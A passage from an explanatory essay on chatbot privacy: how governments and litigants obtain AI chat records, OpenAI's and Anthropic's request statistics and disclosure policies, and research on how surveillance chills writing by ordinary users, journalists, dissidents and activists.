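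An AI company is badly placed to judge whether a political debate is being manipulated. If McCollum had asked ChatGPT to improve her petition, OpenAI might have seen a draft and perhaps some party material, but not the party's bank records. Consultants, like covert operations, write in other people's voices and send reports on the results. To tell a consultant's legal, disclosed work from a covert operation, the company would need to know what the consultant later told the public.

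### Should OpenAI have kept quiet?

If AI companies never published cases that touched their own interests, foreign governments could interfere in debates about AI with less risk of exposure. Residents who oppose a data centre for honest reasons would also be worse off, because they have good reason to want fake allies out of their campaign. If OpenAI had not published its report, the public would have had only the rumours that were already circulating. Masley, a critic of those rumours, cites the report's finding of little or no engagement as a reason to doubt that China had much influence.

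Google and Microsoft publish this kind of research too. Google's regular bulletin on influence operations is brief and typically lists the country involved, the number of channels or accounts removed, and what they posted about. Microsoft has published longer studies of foreign campaigns aimed at American voters. Mandiant, a security company that Google now owns, investigated the 2022 campaign against rare earth companies and found that the fake accounts had attracted little engagement.

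Mandiant was studying attacks on other companies, which made its conclusions easier to trust. Google and Microsoft would find it harder to claim neutrality about data centres, since both build them. A university group such as Linvill's has no comparable stake, but it can see only the public posts unless an AI company shares more.

Without withholding anything, OpenAI could have reduced the misunderstanding by disclosing its own interest on the first page, telling readers what was known about electricity prices, and giving the data centre campaign its own impact rating. Some headlines might still have exaggerated the findings, but an official who read the report would have had less excuse to treat a resident's complaint about her electricity bill as Chinese propaganda.

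## Can governments obtain the records?

An official who suspects that a resident's complaint is foreign propaganda can demand the records of the resident's AI account if his agency has the power to open an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic comply with demands they consider lawful, and what they hand over depends mostly on which legal document the agency has.

### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

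Suppose the dam is in the United States. Somebody has damaged a digger at the site, and the police have found a leaflet opposing the dam next to the digger. The leaflet has an email address but no name. The secretary wrote the leaflet with ChatGPT, using an account under the same address, but had nothing to do with the damage.

A subpoena is the easiest document for the police to get. It is a written demand for records and normally doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. The police can use it to make a non-content request, which asks for account details but not for anything the user wrote. At OpenAI, those details include the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history.

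With a court order, the police can get more detailed records, such as logs of when and from where somebody connected. To get the order under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when communications companies may or must give up users' data, they have to show a judge specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

The police generally need a search warrant to request content, which includes prompts, replies and uploaded files. A judge issues one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police are looking for. OpenAI's government request policy (2026) is to give law enforcement content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Anthropic requires "valid legal process" and gives subpoenas and warrants as examples, but doesn't specify which it requires for content. EFF praised OpenAI for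 being explicit about warrants and suggested that Anthropic "could stand to be more precise".

These rules protect what the secretary wrote better than they protect her name. That makes sense for most people, because their chats reveal more about them than their billing details do. But the police already have the leaflet and don't know who wrote it, which they could probably find out with a subpoena.

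It isn't settled whether the US Constitution requires the government to get a warrant for AI chats, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, prosecutors can argue that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company. EFF responds that courts have long protected the contents of letters and emails, and that chats deserve the same protection. The lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) think the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* weakened the government's argument, although the decision doesn't mention AI.

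It is also unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI companies at all. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn discusses this question in a published lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). Congress wrote the law for services that carry messages or store and process customers' data. A chatbot does process data, but some of the law's protections apply only if the company is not allowed to use the content for other services. Those protections might not apply if a company reserves the right to train its models on chats. Users would then depend more on the Fourth Amendment and on the company's policy, which it can change.

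### Emergencies, preservation and secret orders

In an emergency, the police can ask for data without any of these documents. OpenAI may agree if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The police have to describe the danger, explain why there is no time for normal legal process, and show how the data would help. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm or death. A propaganda campaign might qualify if it published dissidents' addresses and urged people to attack them, but an ordinary campaign shouldn't, and neither should damage to a digger.

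In a preservation request, an agency tells a company to save a copy of a user's data while the agency seeks legal authority to see it. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval to send one. OpenAI saves the data for 90 days and will extend that by another 90 if asked. If the secretary deleted her chat on 2 March and the police sent a request on 20 March, OpenAI could still have a copy in mid-September, though it usually keeps deleted chats for only 30 days. She might not know, because OpenAI says only that it may tell users about preservation requests "when circumstances warrant".

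National security investigators have separate powers. The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval to obtain limited information about a user's identity, and it often forbids the company to reveal the letter. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can also obtain content, including through orders from a court that usually meets in secret. These powers are especially relevant to covert influence operations, because investigators who suspect a foreign government may treat the case as intelligence work rather than an ordinary crime.

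American companies are allowed to report these demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for each of 2023 and 2024. Because every range starts at zero, readers can't tell whether either company received any demands in these periods.

### Demands from abroad

OpenAI's American company serves most users, while its Irish company serves those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge to get data from the Irish company. Other governments usually have to go through official channels, such as a treaty under which one country collects evidence for another.

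However, both OpenAI companies may sometimes answer a foreign government directly. They may do so only if a company in that country would have to obey the demand, and if disclosure is consistent with international human rights norms and the law where the OpenAI company is based. OpenAI itself decides whether a demand meets these conditions.

A Russian request for the drafts of an exile who writes against the Kremlin should be easier to refuse than a friendly democracy's request to identify people who insulted its president, where that is a crime. The United States also has agreements that let certain countries, including Britain, send orders directly to American companies. The law authorizing these agreements forbids using such orders to infringe freedom of speech, but countries disagree about what speech that freedom covers.

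OpenAI's published totals don't divide government data requests by country, so a dissident can't tell whether her own government has ever asked for data, or whether OpenAI refused.

### Would the user find out?

OpenAI promises to tell users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. It may also stay silent in exceptional circumstances, such as when telling the user could endanger someone. If a court has imposed a gag order, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. Anthropic makes a similar promise, with exceptions for legal bans, emergencies and cases where a child is at risk.

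Advance notice gives the secretary a chance to hire a lawyer and ask a court to block the demand. She has more reason than OpenAI to fight it, and she may know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as where she was when somebody damaged the digger.

When a government wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally tells it to ask the customer first. This helps an organisation that is willing to resist. But an employee of a human rights group would depend on her employer to challenge the demand and to tell her about it.

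### When the company starts the disclosure

AI companies can also contact the authorities without being asked. Anthropic changed its wording on this in the consumer privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the new policy beside the one from January.

Under the July policy, Anthropic may share personal data with governments, law enforcement or other third parties if it has a "good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" to comply with the law or an enforceable government request, prevent serious harm to people or property, address "fraud or other illegal activity", enforce its terms, or protect the rights and safety of the company, its users or others.

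The old version was also broad. It mentioned giving data to regulatory authorities "to assist in investigations", and it let Anthropic share data with third parties to protect someone's safety or enforce legal rights. The new version adds the good-faith test but also names law enforcement. It doesn't require the illegal activity to be serious or specify which country's law decides what is illegal. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change only as "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties".

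This clause is in tension with Anthropic's promise to require legal process. Police who ask about the secretary need a subpoena or warrant unless there is an emergency, but Anthropic's privacy policy requires neither if the company approaches the police first. The Stored Communications Act would limit such disclosures, but it is uncertain whether the Act applies.

OpenAI also reserves the right to share data on its own initiative. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's privacy policy, the company may disclose data without the user's consent for legal or safety reasons.

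There are good reasons to allow some disclosures of this kind. A company that discovers a plan to kidnap a dissident should be able to report it before the police ask about the account. Sharing information with other companies also helps. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after a tip from OpenAI.

The company may be wrong about the user. If Anthropic mistook the secretary for a foreign propagandist, it could rely on the part of the clause about enforcing its terms and give her name to the authorities without a judge first examining the evidence. She might not hear about it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to notify users concern government demands and don't mention disclosures that the company initiates.

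Both companies publish the number of reports of child sexual abuse material they send to a national clearing house. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Neither company publishes a comparable count of the influence operations it refers to governments.

### How many requests do the companies receive?

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024, not counting national security demands, and reported 71 for the second half. The total reached 309 in late 2025 and 794 in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The early 2026 total is about eleven times the one for the second half of 2024.

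| Period | Non-content requests | Led to disclosure | Content requests | Led to disclosure | Emergency requests | Led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | Not given | 146 | Not given | 28 | Not given |

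The table leaves out the first half of 2025. The percentages are calculated from OpenAI's totals.

OpenAI's user numbers also grew during this period, so the rise doesn't show by itself that governments became more interested in each user. Police may have learned that chatbot records exist and can be useful. One request can also cover several people. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed details of 307 accounts in response to 146 non-content requests.

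OpenAI disclosed data in response to most content requests. The totals don't show whether this was because the warrants were sound or because the company rarely resisted. When a request produced nothing, OpenAI may have refused it, or the account may have had no data. The emergency requests in late 2025 are more encouraging for privacy, because OpenAI disclosed data in only one case out of ten.

Anthropic's figures are much smaller. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received no requests at all. The second half brought the following:

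| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

These were still the newest figures on Anthropic's website in late July 2026. Anthropic sends governments to its business customers, which may keep its numbers down because a demand that a customer answers might never appear in Anthropic's reports.

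None of these figures shows how many requests concerned political speech. A subpoena for the name of a fraudster and one for the name of a protest organiser would each count as one non-content request. The companies could publish the types of offence under investigation, at least in broad categories, although police may sometimes cite a minor offence to hide their real interest.

### Searching for whoever entered a prompt

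In the cases so far, the police knew which account they wanted. In a reverse prompt search, they have some text but no suspect, and they ask the company to identify whoever entered it.

The best-known example comes from a child abuse case. According to heise online's *Precedent*, Homeland Security investigators had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected operator or moderator of at least 15 forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his exchanges with it. One prompt, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*, asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* pointed out that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with his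 alleged crimes, but they could still help to identify him.

DHS investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to provide information about a user. Brewster revealed the warrant in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (2025), after a court in Maine unsealed the records. Pfefferkorn drew attention to the word "known" in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), because similar warrants may still be under seal. The government had arrested a suspect by the time she wrote.

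This search was fairly narrow, since very few people are likely to have entered those exact prompts. The agents already had good reason to think that whoever did was involved in a serious crime. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) considers the request "appropriately scoped" but warns that governments could misuse the technique without safeguards.

Suppose the leaflet about the dam has no email address this time. The police suspect that a chatbot wrote it, so they pick out an unusual sentence and ask OpenAI which accounts have a chat containing that sentence. If OpenAI still has the secretary's chat, a search could find her. The police could then seek a warrant for her other conversations, which might include the association's minutes and her private opinion of the mayor.

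The search could also find people who had nothing to do with writing the leaflet. A journalist may have pasted it into ChatGPT for a summary, a neighbour may have asked for a translation, and a police officer may have asked whether a machine wrote it. Searching for a common slogan would be worse than searching for an unusual sentence, because the slogan might match thousands of accounts.

In the United States, writing a leaflet against a dam isn't a crime, so the police shouldn't be able to get a warrant for that alone. But if the leaflet is found beside a damaged digger, they have a crime to investigate. A judge might reasonably think that whoever left the leaflet there knows something about the damage, even if half the valley had been given copies. A government that treats criticism as a crime could seek the records because of the leaflet alone.

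OpenAI's policy offers some protection by requiring a valid request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. A long, distinctive prompt might meet that requirement, but a slogan shouldn't. EFF wants AI companies to go further by promising to fight bulk demands in court and publishing how many they receive. The totals from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how many requests were bulk demands.

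Police have used similar methods with other technology. In the case that led to *Chatrie*, they knew a bank robber had carried a phone but had no suspects. Lawfare explains that they used a geofence warrant to ask Google to identify everyone whose phone had been near the bank around the time of the robbery. Police have also used keyword warrants to find people who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. EFF notes that Google eventually changed its systems to make mass searches of location data difficult or impossible.

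AI companies can also choose whether to hold records that a government could obtain. Abdalla cites Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who says that what a government can get depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a user. Monitoring for influence operations gives companies a reason to keep both the data and the link. An investigator who wants to match comments on X with the ChatGPT account used to write them needs stored text, a way to search it and a link to an account, and a reverse prompt search requires the same things.

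### Attempts to unmask critics on other services

The following cases show that the American government has tried to identify its anonymous critics, but they involve social media companies, so they are only analogies.

In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security demanded that Meta identify whoever ran MontCo Community Watch, a group of Facebook and Instagram accounts that reported sightings of immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the demand in court on the anonymous user's behalf, and the department withdrew it in January 2026.

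Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports that the Justice Department issued subpoenas about people who had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Regan, a lawyer for one of them, said some of her client's posts were only an expletive followed by "ICE". The subpoena didn't specify which post had caught the government's attention.

Regan suspected it was a post that seemed to mention where an ICE officer had lived. The officer had shot Renee Good, a protester in Minnesota. The government could have a legitimate reason to investigate a post that might lead people to an officer's home. But Regan couldn't tell which law her client was supposed to have broken, and the Justice Department declined to comment.

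In both cases the users learned about the demand and found lawyers. A user who never hears about a demand has no chance to find one. AI records could also reveal more than Reddit's or Meta's, because they include drafts that a critic never posted.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

Private parties can also obtain records. If the company building the dam sued over the leaflet, it could ask a court for a civil subpoena to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) requires such demands to come through a California court and says it will tell users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. OpenAI may object if the company is suing the secretary and hasn't first tried to get the material from her.

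The largest known civil demand came from newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in FRB Law's *The Surveillance State*. The duty to save new chats ended that September. People who had deleted political drafts in the meantime could no longer assume that OpenAI had erased them.

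Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported her finding that the company hadn't explained why users' privacy was at risk when a protective order restricted what the newspapers could do with the logs. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote them. The newspapers wanted to study how ChatGPT produces its answers, not to identify anyone, so the order threatened an individual dissident much less than a warrant naming her would. But it shows that a court can order a company to keep and hand over chats for reasons unrelated to anything the users did.

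Users also can't assume that legal privilege protects what they tell a chatbot. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege didn't cover documents that a defendant charged with fraud had produced with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that it might disclose their data to the authorities. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that in June a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, but didn't decide whether the search would collect privileged material. If an activist asks a chatbot how to defend herself after an arrest at a protest, prosecutors might therefore be able to use the conversation as evidence against her.

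### Why governments want access

Police have sensible reasons to want these records, and it would be strange if they could get a warrant for a suspect's diary but not for the same thoughts typed into a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the cases in which investigators have sought or used chatbot conversations. The government cited a defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT in an arson prosecution over the January 2025 fires in the Los Angeles area.

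Governments can also do more about covert influence operations than AI companies can. OpenAI can ban the contractor who writes against the dam for a foreign ministry, but prosecutors can obtain his bank records and find out who pays him. If he works in the United States without registering as a foreign agent, they may be able to charge him. Dissidents could benefit too. When Chinese operators pose as US immigration officials to frighten someone living in America, the victim needs help from the police more than she needs OpenAI to ban another account.

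A warrant also requires a judge's approval, unlike a company's private investigation. If the case goes to trial, the defendant can challenge the evidence in public. These safeguards are a reason to prefer a warrant to a quiet disclosure by the company, but they don't help much when a subpoena for a user's name is enough to cause the harm.

Neither the companies' reports nor the legal analyses cited here describe a government using AI chat logs against a dissident or a journalist. Such cases may still exist, since warrants can stay sealed for years, the company totals don't show who the targets were, and most of the legal analysis concerns the United States. A government also may not need the AI company's help. A police officer who seizes the secretary's phone and gets past the lock can read her chats if she is still logged in to ChatGPT.

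## Do people write less freely when they know they are watched?

The secretary can keep her opinion of the mayor out of all these records by never typing it. If she holds back because she is afraid of who might read it, monitoring has chilled her speech.

Monitoring will make the secretary write less freely only if she knows or suspects that someone may read what she types, and fears what would follow. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two theories of this fear. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought people mainly fear punishment. Courts and prosecutors make mistakes, so people avoid even lawful acts that might get them into trouble. Daniel Solove's theory is broader and includes the fear that the authorities will label someone a deviant, or that the information will leak. The secretary has little reason to expect prosecution over a dam, but in a small valley she might well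 worry that what she typed would leak.

A woman who wants an AI system's help writing against a dam, and who knows her requests are monitored, could react in several ways, some much less harmful than others. She could leave her association's membership list out of the prompt, which protects the members and loses her almost nothing. But if she decides not to write against the dam at all, people in the valley miss an argument they might have wanted to hear.

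### What happened after the Snowden leaks

Much of the best-known evidence comes from comparing what people did before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers could make this comparison because the news reached so many people. In a 2014 Pew survey, 87% of American adults had heard at least something about the government collecting calls, emails and other online communications.

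Penney counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security had listed as related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, a method called interrupted time series analysis.

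He left out the article on Hamas because two conflicts in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the other articles immediately dropped by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and after the drop they fell by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell 15% that June, so the leaks could explain about 10 percentage points of the drop. Views of infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%, which wasn't statistically significant.

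Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). So even with terrorism, the typical person didn't expect to stay away, although a frightened minority may have expected to.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the study's care but noted that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) put the mobile share of views at about 12% at the start of the period and 32% at the end. The shift to phones could explain much of the downward trend after June, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month. It should also have affected the comparison articles, since their counts left out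 phones too.

Salzberg, a statistician, was working for the US Justice Department, which was defending the NSA in a lawsuit where Penney had given evidence. His more serious objection was about timing. Views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before Snowden's documents became public. The model allowed for only one turning point, so what looked like fear of the NSA could have been fading interest in the bombing. English Wikipedia also tends to lose readers in the summer, when students are on holiday.

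Penney responded by trying other months as the turning point and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg replied that many of these tests were near-duplicates and that none allowed for events like the Boston bombing. He also looked at later data, roughly adjusted for phone use, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. But he didn't offer a model, so he never estimated how much of the drop would remain after accounting for the bombing. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the 25% figure and the claim of a lasting decline, but it doesn't show that nobody was deterred.

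Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same months. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they used 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the US government fell by about 5% in the United States. Tucker said there were many reasons to expect no effect, including that few people might care about the revelations (quoted in Wittes, 2014, *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*).

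The data in the version of the study that Penney discussed ended in mid-December 2013, so they couldn't show whether the effect lasted. Salzberg also noticed that when Marthews and Tucker adjusted for more variables in one check, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

### Staying quiet about unpopular opinions

Reading about dirty bombs is very different from writing a political opinion, which Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment comes closer to testing. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that the experiment builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who think they are in the minority are less likely to say what they believe.

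Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that most participants either supported government surveillance or tolerated it. When they had surveillance in mind, these people spoke out more if they thought most others agreed with them and less if they thought they were in the minority. Schneier on Security's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016) quotes the study's abstract, which also reports that the effect depends on whether people accept surveillance as necessary. People who approve of monitoring can therefore still speak less because of it when they think they hold a minority view.

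The experiment used one invented post, and the participants had little to lose. It also concerned opinions that other people would see. A chatbot user's friends don't see what she writes in a chat, so she may feel free to write things there that she would never post. But if she fears a record of her words more than her neighbours' disapproval, she may be most careful in the chat.

Surveys of writers suggest larger effects. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, cited by Penney, 28% of writers said they had "curtailed or avoided" certain online activities for fear of surveillance. But people tend to exaggerate how much they act on their privacy concerns, and writers who worry about surveillance may be more likely to answer a survey about it. In a Pew survey of the general public, 25% of those who knew about the surveillance said they had changed how they used technology.

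Some groups seem to have changed their behavior more than the general public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, looked at studies of surveillance since 9/11 and listed American Muslims, journalists, lawyers and writers among those who have substantially changed how they work and live.

### What chatbot users hold back

People reveal more to chatbots than they did to Google in 2013. A search is usually a few words, while a chatbot encourages people to write complete thoughts and ask follow-up questions. Privacy experts in *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, a *New York Times* story carried by The Star, say the risk of handing data to a technology company is roughly what it always was, but that people now share much more. Users therefore have more reason to fear these records, but many don't act as if they do.

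*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average participants doubted their own chats would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. These figures don't show what people left out, such as whether someone who asked about an illness mentioned having it.

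A friendly chatbot may make people even less cautious. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most had done nothing to protect their privacy.

People with more to lose are sometimes more careful. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) found that some LGBTQ+ users hesitated to tell a chatbot about their identity, partly because they feared the wrong people would get the information. Others valued the chatbot as a private listener because they hadn't come out to anyone else. These users most need a private outlet, and a leak would also hurt them most.

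The closest parallel to fear of asking AI systems for political writing may be fear of asking them about abortion, because some American states punish abortion. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women in restrictive states worried more about asking chatbots for abortion-related information, mainly because they feared criminalisation. Some participants kept separate accounts for personal and professional use.

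There is much less evidence about politics. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which individual users rarely shared information about their personal beliefs. They may have been afraid to, or they may have had no reason to, as most people don't when they want a recipe or a cover letter.

A few small pieces of evidence suggest that telling people about monitoring can change what they write. Participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) used a chatbot with a panel that pointed out private information. Seven said the study had made them more careful, and one had started removing or faking personal details before sending a prompt. But they said so at the end of a study about privacy, when the subject was fresh in their minds.

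*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) looked at what ChatGPT users wrote on Reddit and found that some worried about human reviewers. Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, used to display a notice that human reviewers processed users' conversations. One user quoted that notice when advising others not to enter anything private. Other users complained that ChatGPT had no similar warning.

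In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes his own social media research, in which some participants who knew he was monitoring them posted less often, showed less emotion and tried to use more "appropriate" language. They had agreed to take part and had no reason to fear the police. This suggests that being watched can change how people write even when the watcher is harmless.

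### Most people don't know what can happen to a chat

People who don't know that others can read their chats have no reason to hold back. Many users seem not to know this, although the surveys that asked about it most directly come from organisations with commercial interests.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that only 25% of respondents knew the government could subpoena AI chats. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* used this figure to claim that "as many as 75 percent" were unaware. In the same survey, 43% knew none of the listed facts about AI privacy, which included that employees can review chats. The sample was nearly 2,000 American adults, according to 9to5Mac, and included people who don't use AI and have less reason to know. DuckDuckGo also runs its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, which it promotes as private.

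A California law firm found a lower figure, 50%, when it asked 1,000 adults who had used chatbots whether they knew a court could obtain their conversations, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025). Half didn't know. The firm also has an interest in the result, since worried people may hire a lawyer instead of asking ChatGPT.

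Tran and colleagues had no product to sell, and the users they surveyed were already sceptical about privacy. But their survey asked about privacy in general, and a user can suspect that her chats aren't private without knowing that a subpoena could reveal her name. The share of users who know about government access is therefore uncertain, but probably well below 100%.

TechRadar describes a Florida woman who faced charges after Anthropic's system flagged her Claude conversations, staff reviewed them and the company contacted the police. An executive at Proton, which sells a rival AI assistant, said the woman had reportedly used Claude as a diary and hadn't known that staff could read it. If she didn't know, monitoring didn't make her write less freely.

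Telling people about monitoring can therefore increase its chilling effect, even if the amount of monitoring stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people have sensitive political drafts to write, and 250 of them know that the police can obtain chats. If a fifth of those who know hold back, monitoring chills 50 people, and 750 are exposed without realising it. If the company then puts up a clear notice, so that 900 people know, and a fifth of them hold back, the number chilled rises to 180.

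A company that wanted only to minimise the chilling effect would therefore keep quiet about its monitoring. But the extra 130 people had been taking a risk they would have avoided if they had understood it, so leaving them ignorant doesn't seem to help them. People may also find out anyway. The NSA's programmes deterred few people while they were secret, but then the public learned about them all at once from a newspaper.

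The notice might also affect people more or less strongly than this example assumes. Neither the law firm's survey nor DuckDuckGo's measured what people would do. In the first, 51% said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew about subpoenas, according to KEYT. In the second, 58% were uncomfortable once they had heard the facts.

Disclosure might even reassure some users, such as those who imagine that staff read everything. Tran and colleagues gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. People found this more acceptable if they had consented, or if the data was anonymous or had personal details removed. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital, a government agency or a technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism. If people judge political monitoring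 the same way, explaining that a company is looking for foreign propagandists won't reassure many of them, and the company would do better to keep their names away from the text.

### Journalists

A journalist might use a chatbot to translate propaganda posts, prepare questions for an interview or summarise hundreds of leaked files. Summarising leaked files is the most dangerous of these for other people. If a memo went to only six officials, the wording of their copies may differ enough to identify the one who leaked it. The lawyer Phil James told TechRadar that redacting a name "doesn't mean they're not identifiable".

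The chat could also reveal what the journalist suspects but can't yet prove, and whom she plans to approach next. Her source took a risk by trusting her and probably never agreed to trust an AI company as well.

Some news and fact-checking organisations use open models, which they can run on their own equipment, though the police could still seize it. Tran and colleagues attribute this choice to concern about what happens to chat data.

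This is a good solution for a newspaper with technical staff. A freelancer with an old laptop may have to use a smaller model that translates badly, or go without. She could hire a human translator for the leaked files, but that would be slower and more expensive, and the translator would also see their contents. She might also drop the story. Readers would never find out, which is one reason this kind of harm is hard to count.

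### Dissidents and exiles

For a dissident who writes under a false name, the worst thing about a chat record may be that it links her account to her article. The article is public, and her government may already have read it. The account might contain her real name, her payment card and every draft. If she asked the chatbot to change her style so that nobody at home would recognise it, the record contains both versions.

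A political writer may be less afraid of the AI company than of a hacker, or of a government that persuades the company to cooperate. Her relatives could suffer for what she writes even if she lives abroad. Hiding her identity from the company could itself get her flagged.

She has a few alternatives, such as Duck.ai. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the service doesn't store chats by default, and it removes users' IP addresses before passing their prompts to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies still receive the text, and a prompt about her brother's arrest in a particular village may identify her without an IP address.

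Other alternatives are worse. Fear of monitoring could push her from ChatGPT to an obscure free chatbot, which may have weaker security or closer ties to her government. Tran and colleagues mention WotNot, a chatbot provider that accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in December 2024 through an unprotected cloud system.

If she doesn't use AI, she may have to write to foreign journalists or officials in a language she speaks poorly, while the state contractor working against her will still write in fluent English.

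### Activists

Activists' secrets are usually less dangerous than dissidents' secrets, but they involve more people. A group's chats might include its members' names, the place where a march will start, and an argument about whether to block the road. EFF gives "how to protect myself at a protest" as an example of a question that can reveal someone's politics, and predicts that people would ask chatbots for less help if these exchanges had no privacy protection. The prediction is reasonable, but EFF offers no measurements to support it.

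Separate accounts, like those some women in the abortion study used, can keep a relative or an employer from coming across a chat. They offer less protection from the AI company, which may link the accounts anyway.

A simpler precaution is to leave out the details. The secretary can ask for a leaflet about "a dam above a village" and fill in the names herself, then plan the meeting by phone or on paper. She still gets nearly all the benefit of using the AI. This works less well for summarising minutes or analysing a planning document, because those tasks depend on the details.

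Companies that sell private AI tools advise people to go further. ExpressVPN's lawyer told TechRadar that people should consider services that encrypt conversations so that the provider can't read them. Her company had recently built such a service. Saha, who isn't selling a product, also favours AI that runs on the user's own device. EFF puts more of the burden on AI companies. It wants them to hold less data and to warn users before complying with a legal demand, so that users have time to fight it.

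Caution harms some groups more than others. The company building the dam can pay a public relations agency, or perhaps negotiate a contract under which the AI company keeps no text. The residents' association relies on a volunteer with a laptop, so it loses more if she decides that the chatbot isn't safe.

### Hasn't chatbot use kept growing?

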